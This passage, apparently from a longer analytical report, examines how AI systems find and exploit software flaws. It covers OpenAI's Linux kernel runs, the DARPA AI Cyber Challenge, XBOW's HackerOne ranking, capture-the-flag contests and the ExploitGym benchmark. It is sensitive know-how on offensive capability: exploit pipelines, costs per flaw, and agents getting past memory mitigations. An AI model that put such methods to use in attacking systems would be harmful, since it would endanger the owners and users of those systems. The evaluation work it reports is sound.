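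Anthropic's models kept finding flaws in old kernel code, but the searches were separate, so their results can't show how much more one model finds than another. OpenAI's counts look more like a series. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) announced the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised security model, and said that the company's models had found critical vulnerabilities in the kernel. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* reports that GPT-5.5-Cyber produced 24 exploits for local privilege escalation, which give an ordinary user full control of a machine. GPT-5.6 Sol produced 166 in July, and an unreleased model produced 948 in October.

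The count of exploits rose almost sevenfold from 24 to 166, then almost sixfold to 948. These numbers are a poor basis for extrapolation because OpenAI may have searched much less of the kernel in June, and a count of exploits is weak evidence of a model's ability unless the effort behind it is also known. Costs are known only for the July and October runs.

### How the October run worked

OpenAI published *A thousand fewer paths to root*, its account of the October run, on 4 November 2026. The report does not name the model, but ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* identifies it as GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI unveiled the next day.

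The agents searched the latest kernel version as of mid-October. They tested their exploits on machines running a common desktop version of Linux with its usual protections on. They aimed to start as an ordinary user and become root, the account with full control of the machine.

Scout agents first picked out the security-relevant code that an ordinary user could reach. Analyst agents then took 12 hours to read it and list the suspected flaws. Triage agents spent 30 hours trying to trigger each suspected flaw in an isolated virtual machine, and other agents tried to turn the most promising ones into exploits. Finally, agents wrote a patch for each flaw that gave root access. The table combines figures from Help Net Security and Enter.co's *OpenAI*.

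| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Code selected | 5,034 targets, with 2.8 million of over 40 million lines |
| Suspected flaws | 2,308 |
| Flaws reproduced | 1,724 |
| Working root exploits | 1,169 |
| Distinct flaws behind those exploits | 948 |

The agents also produced 291 demonstrations of information leaks, in which the kernel reveals data it should keep secret. The whole run cost $1,213,430 in credits for OpenAI's models, or about $1,280 for each of the 948 flaws. Infobae's *OpenAI gastó USD 1,2 millones en agentes de IA para hallar fallas* (2026) reports that OpenAI regards these costs as a ceiling, because it expects better tools to lower them. The figure excludes the work of the people who built the system and checked its results.

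The agents found about one flaw that gives root access for every 3,000 lines they searched. That rate can't be applied to the rest of the kernel because the scouts had picked out the code most likely to contain such flaws.

### How OpenAI counted the flaws

The count fell from 1,169 exploits to 948 flaws because several exploits can use the same flaw. Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6 Cyber* says OpenAI grouped the exploits by their proposed patches. In the invented message server, one agent might send a 65-byte message to become an administrator, and another might send a much longer message to overwrite something else. Adding the missing length check, which takes one line, stops both exploits, so they count as a single flaw.

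This rule is sensible, but the total still depends on how the patches are written. Suppose ten functions in the kernel each forget to check a length before calling the same copying function. A programmer could add a check to each of the ten, which would count as ten flaws, or add one check to the copying function, which would count as one. Agents wrote the proposed patches, and the kernel's maintainers might group the same exploits differently. This uncertainty matters more for comparing the total with counts from other projects than for judging whether the kernel had many serious flaws.

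Root access can be checked mechanically. An exploit that starts in an ordinary account and ends in the root account has clearly broken the security rules, so nobody has to argue about whether the behaviour was intended. This standard is much stricter than the one for suspected vulnerabilities in curl, where most reports from Anthropic's scanner turned out to be ordinary bugs.

However, the check can't show which flaw an exploit used. In the early run, 20 of 200 exploits used a different zero-day from the one assigned, and all 20 still gained root access. Such errors can distort the count because two agents assigned different flaws may both exploit the same third flaw, with each exploit credited to the assigned flaw. At the same rate, about 117 of the 1,169 exploits in October would have used the wrong flaw. The actual number was probably lower because, according to Help Net Security, OpenAI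 tightened the agents' instructions after the early run and added an independent check that each exploit used the intended flaw.

OpenAI's security researchers review every exploit, patch and severity rating before sending anything to the kernel's maintainers, and TechRadar reports that they did review all the exploits and patches. The scan and manual analysis together took ten days, so reviewing 948 flaws would have meant about 95 a day. At that pace, a team can confirm that exploits work, but it would have little time to consider whether each patch is the right one or whether two flaws are really the same.

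The triage agents failed to reproduce 584 of the suspected flaws. TechRadar says the model's analysis was wrong in only 3% of these cases, which would be about 18. The others may have been real but hard to trigger, for example because they needed hardware that a virtual machine lacks. If so, the model raised few false alarms, a big change from the low-quality AI reports that maintainers complained about in 2025. These figures don't measure recall, the share of all the flaws in those 2.8 million lines that the agents found.

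### Comparing July with October

OpenAI compares the October run with a July run by GPT-5.6 Sol. Its main result is that the new model found more than five times as many flaws that give root access. Enter.co gives the cost of the July run, so the two can be compared.

| | July | October |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Cyber |
| Cost of using the model | $513,690 | $1,213,430 |
| Flaws giving root access | 166 | 948 |
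| Cost per flaw | $3,095 | $1,280 |

OpenAI spent about 2.4 times as much in October, so GPT-6 Cyber found about 2.4 times as many flaws per dollar as Sol, although it found 5.7 times as many in total. The per-dollar figure probably understates its advantage, because searches usually have diminishing returns and the model may have found more than half of the flaws with the first half of the October budget. With equal budgets and nothing else changed, GPT-6 Cyber would probably have found between 2.4 and 5.7 times as many flaws as Sol. A dollar may also buy a different amount of computing on each model.

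The October run also searched different code, a kernel from mid-October. Infobae reports that the new model found its flaws despite three months of work to harden the code. If maintainers had removed many of the easier flaws by then, the October search was harder and the raw comparison understates the new model's ability. But developers also keep adding code to the kernel, so some of the 948 flaws may not have existed in July. Tracing each flaw to the version that introduced it, as Ozment and Schechter did for OpenBSD, would show how many were new.

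The two runs may also have used different pipelines. OpenAI changed its instructions and checks at least once, and a better pipeline could find more flaws even with the same model. The July run may have covered less code, too. If its scouts picked only half as many targets, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol could not have found the flaws in the code they left out.

Some of the increase probably comes from better exploits rather than better searching. The July and October figures count only flaws that the agents turned into root exploits, so the 166 exclude any flaw that Sol found but could not exploit. On ExploitGym, a test in which a model is given a flaw and has to exploit it, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% and GPT-5.6 Cyber scored 32.1%, according to Hardwareluxx. This evidence is indirect, because GPT-5.6 Cyber is not the model from the July run.

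Maintainers can repair a flaw without an exploit for it. If Sol had listed many of October's flaws in July but failed to exploit them, a maintainer who repaired everything on its list would have been much safer than the 166 exploits suggest.

### How many of the flaws were new

Press accounts of the report do not include the number of July's flaws that turned up again in October. Even if all 166 did, 782 of October's 948 flaws were not among July's finds. Repairing everything that Sol had exploited in July would therefore have removed at most about 18% of what GPT-6 Cyber exploited three months later.

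The overlap between the July and October runs could be used to estimate the total number of exploitable flaws. Suppose that July's 166 flaws had all stayed in the kernel and that the October run found 100 of them again, or about 60%. If it had also found about 60% of all the exploitable flaws in that code, there would be about 1,570 in total. If it had found only 20 of July's flaws again, the same calculation would give about 7,870. Ecologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking some and counting how many marked ones they catch the second time.

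The estimate tends to be too low because flaws that are easy for one model to find are probably easy for the other, so the two runs share more flaws than chance would predict. It also fails if maintainers have repaired the flaws from the first run before the second, as they should. Avoiding this second problem requires running both models on the same version of the kernel.

Some evidence suggests that other searchers were finding the same flaws. By the end of OpenAI's ten days of work, the kernel's developers had already fixed 61 of the 948 flaws and were preparing patches for another 43, and people were publicly discussing a further 299. If these groups are separate, they total 403 flaws, or 43% of the 948.

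Some of the 403 may have become public because OpenAI reported them. But Infobae says that the developers made this progress on their own, and TechRadar cites the figures as a sign that not all the flaws were new. If other people found most of the 403, about two in five of the flaws would have had a second finder within a few weeks, compared with the 15% to 20% within a year that Herr, Schneier and Morris estimated for the vulnerabilities they studied.

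Such an overlap would be evidence against the idea that GPT-6 Cyber finds a wholly different kind of flaw. The model was not public in October, so other people must have found the flaws with older models, with other tools or by reading the code. Much of its advantage would then be speed, since one run found in days what many searchers were finding separately. The remaining 545 flaws are harder to interpret. Other searchers may have been unable to find them, been about to find them, or found them without reporting them.

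### How far the Linux results reach

Almost all of these figures come from OpenAI, which was about to offer the model to selected customers. TechRadar thought the report read like "guerilla marketing" for the model. The kernel fixes are independent evidence for some of the claims, because maintainers would not accept a fix for a flaw that does not exist. They are much weaker evidence for the cost and the comparison with Sol, since outsiders can't repeat either run.

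The October run also searched for only one kind of attack. All 948 flaws require an attacker who can already run programs on the machine, so they do not by themselves let a stranger in from the internet. The flaw that Heelan found with o3 was in a network service, which a search limited to code that matters to ordinary desktop users might not cover. The scouts left out about 93% of the kernel. Much of it may be harmless, but the scouts could have misjudged some of it, and the run gives no evidence about how secure the excluded code is.

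The choice of a desktop version of Linux also matters, because desktop systems turn on many features that a server or an isolation layer can do without. OpenAI also tried its pipeline on an adapted version of kernelCTF, a contest in which Google pays people to break a hardened kernel with a smaller attack surface. In 112 hours, the pipeline produced 21 root exploits and 25 demonstrations of information leaks. Google had accepted 26 root exploits based on zero-days from all the contest's entrants so far in 2026. OpenAI's 21 had not gone through the contest's own checks, and some of the entrants may have used AI themselves.

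These results are strong evidence that years of review and fuzzing had left hundreds of serious flaws in the kernel for AI agents to find. They are weaker evidence about a clean record set by a slightly less capable model, because GPT-5.6 Sol never produced one. It was still finding flaws in July at about $3,100 each, so its 166 exploits were no reason to conclude that few flaws were left. At the same cost per flaw, Sol would have found about 390 more for another $1.2 million. GPT-6 Cyber found 2.4 times that number, so Sol's record would have been a poor forecast, though much better than the human record in the worked example, which was wrong by a factor of 39.

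In that example, the first searcher had to stop finding flaws in the kernel before the second began. OpenAI could test this on Linux by running GPT-5.6 Sol on one fixed version of the kernel until further runs found almost nothing, repairing every flaw it had found, and then running GPT-6 Cyber on the result with the same pipeline. If the stronger model also found almost nothing, a clean scan by an older model would be valuable evidence of security. If it found hundreds of flaws, maintainers would have to repeat the search with every new model, and they would know roughly how many flaws a clean scan can miss.

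## What the DARPA AI Cyber Challenge and hacking rankings measured

Nobody can measure a searcher's recall on real software, because nobody knows how many flaws the software contains. Contest organisers can measure recall if they plant the flaws themselves. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge was the largest contest of this kind for AI. Researchers later tried an ordinary fuzzer on the same planted flaws, allowing a rare direct comparison between AI systems and an older method.

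### The 2025 final

DARPA had held a similar contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, in 2016, before language models could help. Seven cyber reasoning systems, programs that find and repair vulnerabilities without human help, competed for more than eight hours on custom software that nobody had analysed before. According to DARPA (2016), the winner, Mayhem, was then invited to play against people at the DEF CON hacking conference. Mike Walker, who managed the contest, said that any finish above last place for Mayhem "would be shocking".

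The AI Cyber Challenge used real open-source programs in C and Java. In the final, in August 2025, seven systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on 53 challenge projects. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. According to the fullest study of the contest so far, by Zhang and colleagues, 48 of the projects counted towards the score and contained 63 known flaws. The organisers wrote most of these flaws, modelling them on old ones, so that the answers would not already be in a language model's training data.

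In 16 of the 48 projects, the flaws could be anywhere in the code. In the other 32, the systems received a recent change to the program and had to look for flaws in it. The changes with planted flaws were short, between 163 and 1,407 lines.

The organisers set the points by how much work each submission would save a developer, so patches earned more than finds.

| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| An input that triggers a flaw | 1 to 2 |
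| A patch | 3 to 6 |
| A verdict on a code analyser's warning | 0.5 to 1 |
| A bundle linking submissions about the same flaw | −7 to 7 |

Late submissions earned as little as half the points of immediate ones. Teams also lost points for inaccuracy, about 6% if half of their submissions on a project were wrong and 13% if three-fifths were.

The winner earned only about 80 of its 392.8 points by triggering flaws. 42-b3yond-6ug earned 70 points for triggering flaws, the second most of any team, but finished sixth, largely because a bug in its submission code lost it most of its patch points. The final ranking is therefore a poor measure of how well the systems searched for flaws.

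### Three designs

The winner, Team Atlanta, came from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities. Its system ran many search methods side by side, on the principle that a method is worth including if it finds something the others miss. The team's technical report, *ATLANTIS* (2025), describes how the system combined language models with static analysis, fuzzing aimed at particular lines of code, and symbolic execution, which treats the input as an unknown and works out which values would take the program down a given path. The methods passed useful inputs to one another. Eight patching agents with different designs worked on repairs until one produced a valid patch.

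Trail of Bits, which came second, built its system, Buttercup, to follow fixed steps and use language models only where ordinary tools did not work well enough. The models wrote test inputs for the fuzzers, and four agents worked together to write each patch. The team avoided the most powerful reasoning models because it thought cheaper ones could handle the tasks if each was small enough.

Theori, in third place, relied more heavily on agents. Its system, RoboDuck, collected suspected flaws from language models and a static analyser and ranked them by a model's estimate of how likely each was to be real. One agent then wrote an input that reached the suspect code, and another tried to adapt that input to trigger the flaw. RoboDuck could also patch a suspected flaw without triggering it first.

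Trail of Bits (2025) reports that Atlanta spent $103,300, Trail of Bits $39,600 and Theori $31,800. Theori paid the least per point, $151 compared with Atlanta's $263. No team used its whole budget, so money probably didn't limit them.

### How many flaws the systems found

The seven systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. Press reports and official pages give different percentages because the organisers first said they had planted 70 flaws and later corrected this to 63.

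| | Flaws | Share of 70 | Share of 63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | 54 | 77% | 86% |
| Patched | 43 | 61% | 68% |

The lower percentages appear in contest manager Carney's award slides, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, and in CyberScoop's *DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery*. The corrected ones are in DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). That page describes the 68% as a share of the flaws the systems identified, but 43 is 80% of 54, so the 68% must be a share of all the planted flaws.

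The 86% is the combined recall of seven systems. Trail of Bits, which came second, found 28 flaws, so its system's recall was at most 44%. The figures are also much higher than those from the semifinal of August 2024, when teams found 37% of 59 planted flaws and patched 25%, but the two rounds had different rules. In the semifinal, a team could score for a patch only if it had triggered the flaw itself. The organisers dropped this requirement for the final.

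The systems also found real flaws that the organisers had not planted. DARPA counted 18 on the day of the awards, six in C programs and 12 in Java programs. Maintainers had already found and fixed one of the six C flaws. The systems patched 11 of the Java flaws and none of the C ones. Zhang and colleagues, who had access to the complete contest database, count 25 real flaws in ten projects, with patches for 12. They don't explain the difference, which probably arose because the organisers were still checking results when they announced the first count. Nobody knows how many real flaws the systems missed.

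DARPA also gave an average cost of about $152 per competition task. Carney defines a successful task as any scoring input, patch, verdict or bundle, so this is not the cost of finding a flaw. Carney also gives the teams' total spending as $359,000. At $152 each, that would be about 2,400 successes, which seven teams could have reached on so few flaws only if repeats were counted. One malfunctioning system submitted more than 1,200 inputs for a single flaw. The teams spent about $6,600 for each distinct planted flaw they found, though that money also paid for the patches.

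### What an ordinary fuzzer could find

Zhang and colleagues ran a fuzzer three times on every harness that could reach a planted flaw. Each run lasted up to six hours and used 16 processor cores that shared useful inputs. They counted a flaw as found if it turned up in any run.

| | Planted flaws | The fuzzer found | Only the competing systems found | Neither found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 40 | 30 | 8 | 2 |
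| Java | 23 | 4 | 14 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 34 | 22 | 7 |

The fuzzer did well on C programs and badly on Java programs. The Java programs often accept only inputs with a complicated structure, such as XML files, and the fuzzer had poorer sample inputs to start from. Many of the Java flaws also make a program run for too long or use up its memory, which is hard for a fuzzer to handle.

Of the 22 flaws that only the competing systems found, 15 were in projects that came with a recent code change to examine. A language model could read a few hundred new lines, guess what was wrong with them and write an input to trigger the flaw. Two teams had also built fuzzers that target changed lines, but the fuzzers did not help them find any flaw in these projects that the other teams missed.

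Many of the 22 lay behind checks that random changes to an input rarely pass. Some needed a valid PDF containing a form, or a spreadsheet. Others needed text matching a particular pattern, or data that the program would decode or decompress before using it. Suppose the invented message server accepts only compressed messages. A fuzzer that flips a few bits usually ruins the compression, so the server rejects the message. A language model can instead write a short script that builds a message with a length above 64 and then compresses it. Every team that used models to create inputs for its fuzzers had them write such scripts.

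Two of the seven flaws that neither side found required several encryption or encoding steps in a row, and the models' small mistakes added up. The other five were in Java. One Java harness for reading PDFs contained six flaws that made the program hang or run out of memory, and a fuzzer that kept hitting an easy one never reached the ones behind it.

The comparison suggests that language models do more than speed up a fuzzer's search, because many of the flaws they added were of a kind that the fuzzer could hardly reach. A faster version of the same search would have added flaws that the fuzzer was close to finding. In the terms of the two-searcher model, the detection rates were far from proportional, so a long fuzzing record would be a poor guide to what these systems might find.

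The result is harder to apply to old software. A program that people have fuzzed for years should have few flaws left like the 34 that the fuzzer found in a few hours. What remains should be more like the other 29, of which the competing systems found 22. But only seven of those 22 were in projects where the flaw could be anywhere. For the rest, the systems already knew which few hundred lines to suspect, and nobody gets such a hint when searching for a flaw that has been in a program for twenty years. Nobody had previously searched for the planted flaws either, and six hours of fuzzing is a weak substitute for years of it. Zhang and colleagues say that a longer run or a different fuzzer might have found more.

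The fuzzer had an advantage too, because Zhang and colleagues told it which harnesses to use, while the competing systems had to divide their effort among all of them. If DARPA's count of 54 covers the same flaws, the systems together missed two that an ordinary fuzzer could find.

### Why reliability decided the ranking

The organisers designed some of the planted flaws to be easy to find. According to their notes, the flaws in Wireshark, a network analyser, and two other C projects were meant to test patching and the sorting of duplicates. A team could score well on these flaws just by keeping its system running, which several teams failed to do.

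The systems of Trail of Bits and Theori almost stopped scoring about halfway through the contest. Zhang and colleagues think the most likely cause was Wireshark, whose 47 harnesses took up about a terabyte of disk space once compiled. At Lacrosse, which finished last, the program that assigned work ran out of memory and never recovered. Team Atlanta won by a wide margin and its system kept scoring in all seven phases, even though it failed without warning on every challenge from one Java project.

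Systems also lost points through small differences in method. One planted flaw in systemd, a basic component of Linux, crashes the program only the second time it receives the same input. The organisers ran each submitted input 100 times, but systems that tried an input only once discarded correct answers. In another program, five separate overflows were on different lines of the same function, and many systems treated them as one.

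Theori had more points than Trail of Bits before accuracy penalties, but only 44% of its submissions were correct, according to Carney, and it lost second place by 8.7 points.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system using only an ordinary fuzzer and a simple patching agent would have finished in the top three if it had worked reliably. The scores therefore measured engineering at least as much as skill at finding vulnerabilities. Although a high score shows that a team's methods worked, a low score may be due only to an operational failure, such as a full disk.

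Taesoo Kim, who directed the study, belonged to the winning team, Team Atlanta, as did many of his co-authors. Others came from two more finalist teams and from the company that organised the contest, and a gift from Team Atlanta helped pay for the work. The authors therefore had some interest in presenting the winner's reliability as an achievement. But their finding that ordinary tools could have reached the top three does not make the finalists look good, and they have archived their data so that others can check it once DARPA approves its release.

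*OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that all seven systems were largely unusable by anyone but their makers because they depended on cloud infrastructure that no longer existed. Trail of Bits, however, had said in 2025 that anyone could run its system, Buttercup, on a laptop. Chin and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the winning system, adapted that system to run elsewhere and found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them of high severity, in eight OSS-Fuzz projects. This is modest evidence that the winning design can find flaws in code that fuzzers have already tested.

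### Patches that passed the tests but were wrong

Zhang and colleagues also gave the inputs that trigger the 63 flaws to two patching agents: a simple agent from Team Atlanta's system and Claude Code, Anthropic's general programming tool. An automatic check accepted a patch if the program compiled, passed its usual tests and no longer crashed on the input. Two experts then read each accepted patch.

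| | Passed the automatic check | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent | 57 | 31 | 26 (46%) |
| Claude Code | 53 | 33 | 20 (38%) |

Many of the wrong patches hid the crash without removing its cause. For example, agents stopped an endless loop by limiting how many times it could run. Other patches broke something else, including one that made an image library draw the wrong colours along edges. The two leading teams had lower error rates, with 16% to 21% of their patches wrong, partly because they tested each patch against several inputs that triggered the flaw. Counting accepted patches without reading them therefore overestimates how many flaws were fixed.

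### XBOW at the top of HackerOne

HackerOne is a platform through which companies receive vulnerability reports and often pay for them. It ranks the thousands of researchers who submit reports. The start-up XBOW built an AI system that automates penetration testing of websites. According to *XBOW on HackerOne* (Waisman, 2025), the system reached first place in the US ranking in June 2025 and later in the global ranking.

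XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* gives the outcome of nearly 1,060 reports:

| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Flaw fixed | 130 |
| Accepted but not yet fixed | 303 |
| New or awaiting a decision | 158 |
| Duplicate of an earlier report | 208 |
| Informative only | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |

XBOW also claims that companies confirmed every submission as a real security issue, but according to its own figures, companies had accepted 433 reports, about half of those they had decided on. Some of the 209 "informative" reports did describe real flaws, though, which a company's rules excluded.

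If all of XBOW's duplicate reports were valid, somebody had already reported about a third of the valid flaws it found. This share understates the overlap with other searchers, because XBOW could not report flaws that companies had already repaired. The overlap suggests that XBOW was often doing the same work as other searchers, but on more websites.

HackerOne's *Hacking in the Age of AI* supports the same conclusion. HackerOne co-founder Michiel Prins says automated systems do well on flaws with predictable behaviour, such as cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run a hostile script in a visitor's browser. He says individual researchers still find most of the flaws that could seriously damage a business. HackerOne has a financial interest in this claim because it earns its money from programmes that depend on those researchers. It now ranks individuals separately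 from groups and AI systems.

A flaw with predictable behaviour is also easy to confirm. XBOW's system checks a suspected case of cross-site scripting by opening the page in an automated browser to see whether the script runs. Other agents use memory-error detectors as a similar automatic check. In NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who worked on the system, attributes its success to such checks and warns against trusting a language model's report of a vulnerability.

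People did some of the work behind XBOW's ranking. CyberScoop's *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting* reports that XBOW's staff curated the rules of the bounty programmes by hand and built a scoring system to choose targets. They also reviewed each report before submitting it, as HackerOne's policy required.

The choice of targets limits how well such a ranking measures the ability to find flaws in hardened software. Suppose one searcher spends an hour on each of 1,000 websites and finds a simple flaw in 300 of them, while another spends 1,000 hours on a single virtual machine monitor and finds one flaw. The first will probably rank far higher, even if it could never have found the second searcher's flaw. XBOW did find a previously unknown flaw in a widely used product, Palo Alto Networks' GlobalProtect VPN, which affected more than 2,000 machines. That find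 is better evidence of ability against well-defended targets than the other thousand reports are, but it is still weak evidence unless we know how many such products XBOW tried.

Winning a volume ranking may not require one of the strongest models. *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI* (Metz) reports that the security company Tenzai won a three-month HackerOne contest in the summer of 2026 with models from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone, including attackers, can download these models, so owners of ordinary websites should expect more AI attacks, whatever the ranking implies about hardened software.

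### Capture-the-flag contests

In most capture-the-flag contests, the organisers hide a secret text, the flag, behind each challenge, and a team proves it has solved the challenge by submitting the flag. The largest comparison of human and AI teams took place in November 2025 at NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest with 36 challenges on the training platform Hack The Box. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) reports on 958 human teams and 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision.

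Overall, the AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the human teams. Among the top 5% of each group, the ratio fell to 1.69. The AI teams' lead was greatest on medium-difficulty challenges, and there were three challenges that no AI team solved. The best human team solved all 36, and the best AI team solved 32, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026).

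Comparing the best human team with the best AI team gives weaker evidence than it looks, because there were eight times as many human teams. If the two groups had been equally good, the best team would still have been human about 89% of the time. The three challenges that no AI team solved are better evidence that some people could solve problems that the agents of late 2025 could not.

Later results are mixed. In July 2026, an AI system from the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology entered the final of Codegate, an international hacking contest in Seoul. The Korea Times' *Mind against machine* (2026) describes it as an autonomous agent that looked for flaws and repairs at the same time. It came 18th in the general division, and a Japanese team won, according to *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* (유, 2026). About two weeks later, a human team that used several AI agents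 beat 82 others in a car-hacking contest at DEF CON and finished every challenge in half the available time, according to a press release by the winners' employer, AUTOCRYPT (2026).

Results from teams that combine people and AI are hard to interpret. In Hack The Box's main contest of 2026, 17 of the top 25 teams used agents, but strong teams may have adopted AI sooner. Half of all solutions came within 13.8 hours, compared with 26 hours two years earlier. Help Net Security notes that the challenges, the entrants and their tools had all changed, so one can't tell from the data how much of the gain came from AI.

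A faster attacker leaves defenders less time to respond, but speed is less informative about old security records. At NeuroGrid, the best AI teams worked three to four times as fast as the best human teams. If an AI system were four times as fast as people on every flaw, the old record would be wrong by a factor of about four, compared with 39 in the worked example. But a contest measures speed only on challenges that teams solve, so it can't show whether the same factor applies to flaws that people hardly ever find.

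The length of a contest also rules out the hardest flaws, because the organiser of a 72-hour event won't set a challenge that would take experts six months. Teams also know that every challenge has a solution, whereas someone attacking a hardened isolation layer may spend months on code that contains no flaw to find. Google's kernelCTF comes closer to those conditions, because entrants need a real flaw in a hardened kernel and can work on it all year. The root exploits that OpenAI's agents produced on an adapted version of kernelCTF are therefore better evidence of how AI performs against hardened targets than first place in a ranking.

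## From a flaw to a working attack

A program can contain a serious flaw and still withstand attacks for years. An attacker who finds the flaw has to turn it into an exploit, and modern systems have mitigations, defences that make this harder without removing the flaw. Some of the security that people credit to careful programming may therefore be due to mitigations. If AI systems can get past mitigations that stopped human attackers, old security records will be misleading even where the AI finds no new flaws.

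### What mitigations do

Four kinds are common:

- Address randomisation puts a program's code and data at different places in memory each time it starts. An attacker who can overwrite any location still doesn't know which one to overwrite.
- A stack canary is a secret value next to the working data of a running function. A missing length check usually lets the attacker overwrite the canary too, and the program stops when it finds the value changed.
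- Non-executable memory keeps data and instructions apart, so the processor refuses to run instructions that an attacker sends in as data.
- A process sandbox runs the exposed part of a program with few rights, so an attacker who takes control of that part gains little.

None of these defenses would stop the 65-byte message that makes someone an administrator of the invented message server. The administrator marker comes right after the 64-byte space, even if both move to a different place in memory. The one extra byte overwrites the marker but doesn't reach a canary beyond it. The message contains no instructions for the server to run, and a sandbox has to let the server manage its own accounts.

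Taking over the whole machine is much harder. The attacker would usually have to know where things are in memory, which may require a second flaw that, like Heartbleed, leaks the contents of memory. Escaping the sandbox would require a third flaw. Such a combination is called a chain. Carlini and colleagues report nearly a dozen cases in which Mythos Preview chained two, three or four flaws to take full control of a Linux machine.

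When an attack requires a chain of flaws, the gap between weak and strong attackers widens. Suppose an attack needs three flaws, and an attacker has an independent 10% chance of finding and mastering each one. That attacker completes the chain 0.1% of the time. An attacker with a 50% chance at each step completes it 12.5% of the time, which is 125 times as often, though it is only five times as likely to succeed at each step. A long history without successful attacks can therefore be a worse guide to how a system will hold up against a stronger attacker than a long history without newly found flaws. Chains also help defenders, because repairing any one of the three flaws breaks the attack unless the attacker has another flaw to replace it.

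### How often AI models produce exploits

In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. The company had given the model flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine that the next version of the browser fixed. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in a repeat of the experiment and gained partial control of the processor in another 29 attempts.

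The 181 successful attempts may have exploited only a few of the flaws. The exploits also targeted a JavaScript shell, which runs the engine without the rest of the browser, so they did not have to escape the browser's sandbox. But both models worked from the same flaws, so the difference can't be due to Mythos Preview finding better ones.

Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test measured finding and exploiting flaws together. Mythos Preview gained full control of ten fully patched targets and Opus 4.6 gained full control of none, but Opus 4.6 also caused fewer than half as many crashes. If Opus 4.6 had turned crashes into full control at the same rate as Mythos Preview, it would have succeeded about four times on average, with about a 1 in 70 chance of no successes. Mythos Preview was therefore probably better at exploiting flaws as well as finding them, though it may also have found flaws that were easier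 to exploit.

*ExploitGym* (2026), a test by researchers including Elie Bursztein and Dawn Song, measures how well agents exploit flaws separately from how well they find them, by giving each agent an input that triggers a flaw. It covers 898 real flaws in ordinary programs, in V8 (the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome) and in the Linux kernel. The researchers tested several companies' models and worked with Anthropic on the results for Mythos Preview.

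They first gave each agent two hours per flaw with mitigations off, then repeated the successful tasks with standard mitigations on.

| Target | Mythos Preview, off | Mythos Preview, on | GPT-5.5, off | GPT-5.5, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 107 | 25 | 71 | 10 |
| V8 | 38 | 17 | 27 | 3 |
| Linux kernel | 12 | 3 | 22 | 8 |
| Total | 157 | 45 | 120 | 21 |

Mitigations seem to have stopped about three-quarters of these two models' exploits, but some of the repeat attempts would have failed anyway. A model that can exploit a flaw in only half of its attempts will fail to repeat about half of its successes, even if nothing else changes. The two-hour limit may also make the mitigations look stronger than they are. In longer runs with mitigations off, Mythos Preview was still completing new exploits well after two hours.

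Mythos Preview scored higher than GPT-5.5 but failed on 29 of the 120 flaws that GPT-5.5 exploited. Both models also often gained control through a flaw other than the assigned one, Mythos Preview 69 times and GPT-5.5 90 times. The researchers did not count these attacks as successes, though they would have been just as useful to an attacker.

Later ExploitGym scores are much higher. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 120 flaws, or 13%, while Hardwareluxx reports 48.5% for GPT-6 Cyber. But the scores may not be comparable. OpenAI announced 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber in June, more than the 32.1% for the newer GPT-5.6 Cyber. Either the newer model was worse at this task or the conditions had changed, for example through a longer time limit.

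A second test, ExploitBench, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, keeps mitigations on. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, it measures progress in steps, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on it, according to ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team. The test has only 41 flaws, all in V8 and all already repaired, so a perfect score is weak evidence of how a model would do on new flaws in other programs.

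### What an exploit costs

OpenAI spent about $1,280 per flaw in its October run on the Linux kernel. For comparison, it cited past prizes of $20,000 at the Pwn2Own contest and $70,000 at TyphoonPWN for an exploit of the same type. At those rates, the 948 exploits would have earned between $18.9 million and $66.3 million.

Cybernews' *OpenAI’s agent uncovers 1K Linux kernel flaws, saving millions of dollars* treats the higher total as what the work would have cost with human researchers. But contest prizes differ from what researchers would be paid to do the work, and no contest would pay the full amount 948 times. The comparison still suggests that an attacker with such a model could make an exploit for far less than a contest used to pay for one.

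The results on the hardened kernel are more informative about mitigations. Infobae reports that the 21 exploits from OpenAI's adapted version of kernelCTF cost $32,936, or about $1,570 each, only 23% more than on the desktop system. The hardened target may have reduced the number of exploits much more than it raised the price of each one. The two prices are hard to compare, though, because OpenAI spent about 37 times as much on the desktop run, and the last exploits in a long search usually cost more than the first.

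The agents also found new ways around defences. In a sample of 166 exploits, OpenAI's researchers counted ten techniques that were new to them and to outside kernel experts, according to Help Net Security. Enter.co reports that five of the ten change only data. Like the 65-byte message, these five run none of the attacker's own instructions, so non-executable memory doesn't stop them. OpenAI has kept the details secret, so other researchers can't yet judge how new the techniques are.

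### A FreeBSD flaw without the expected defences

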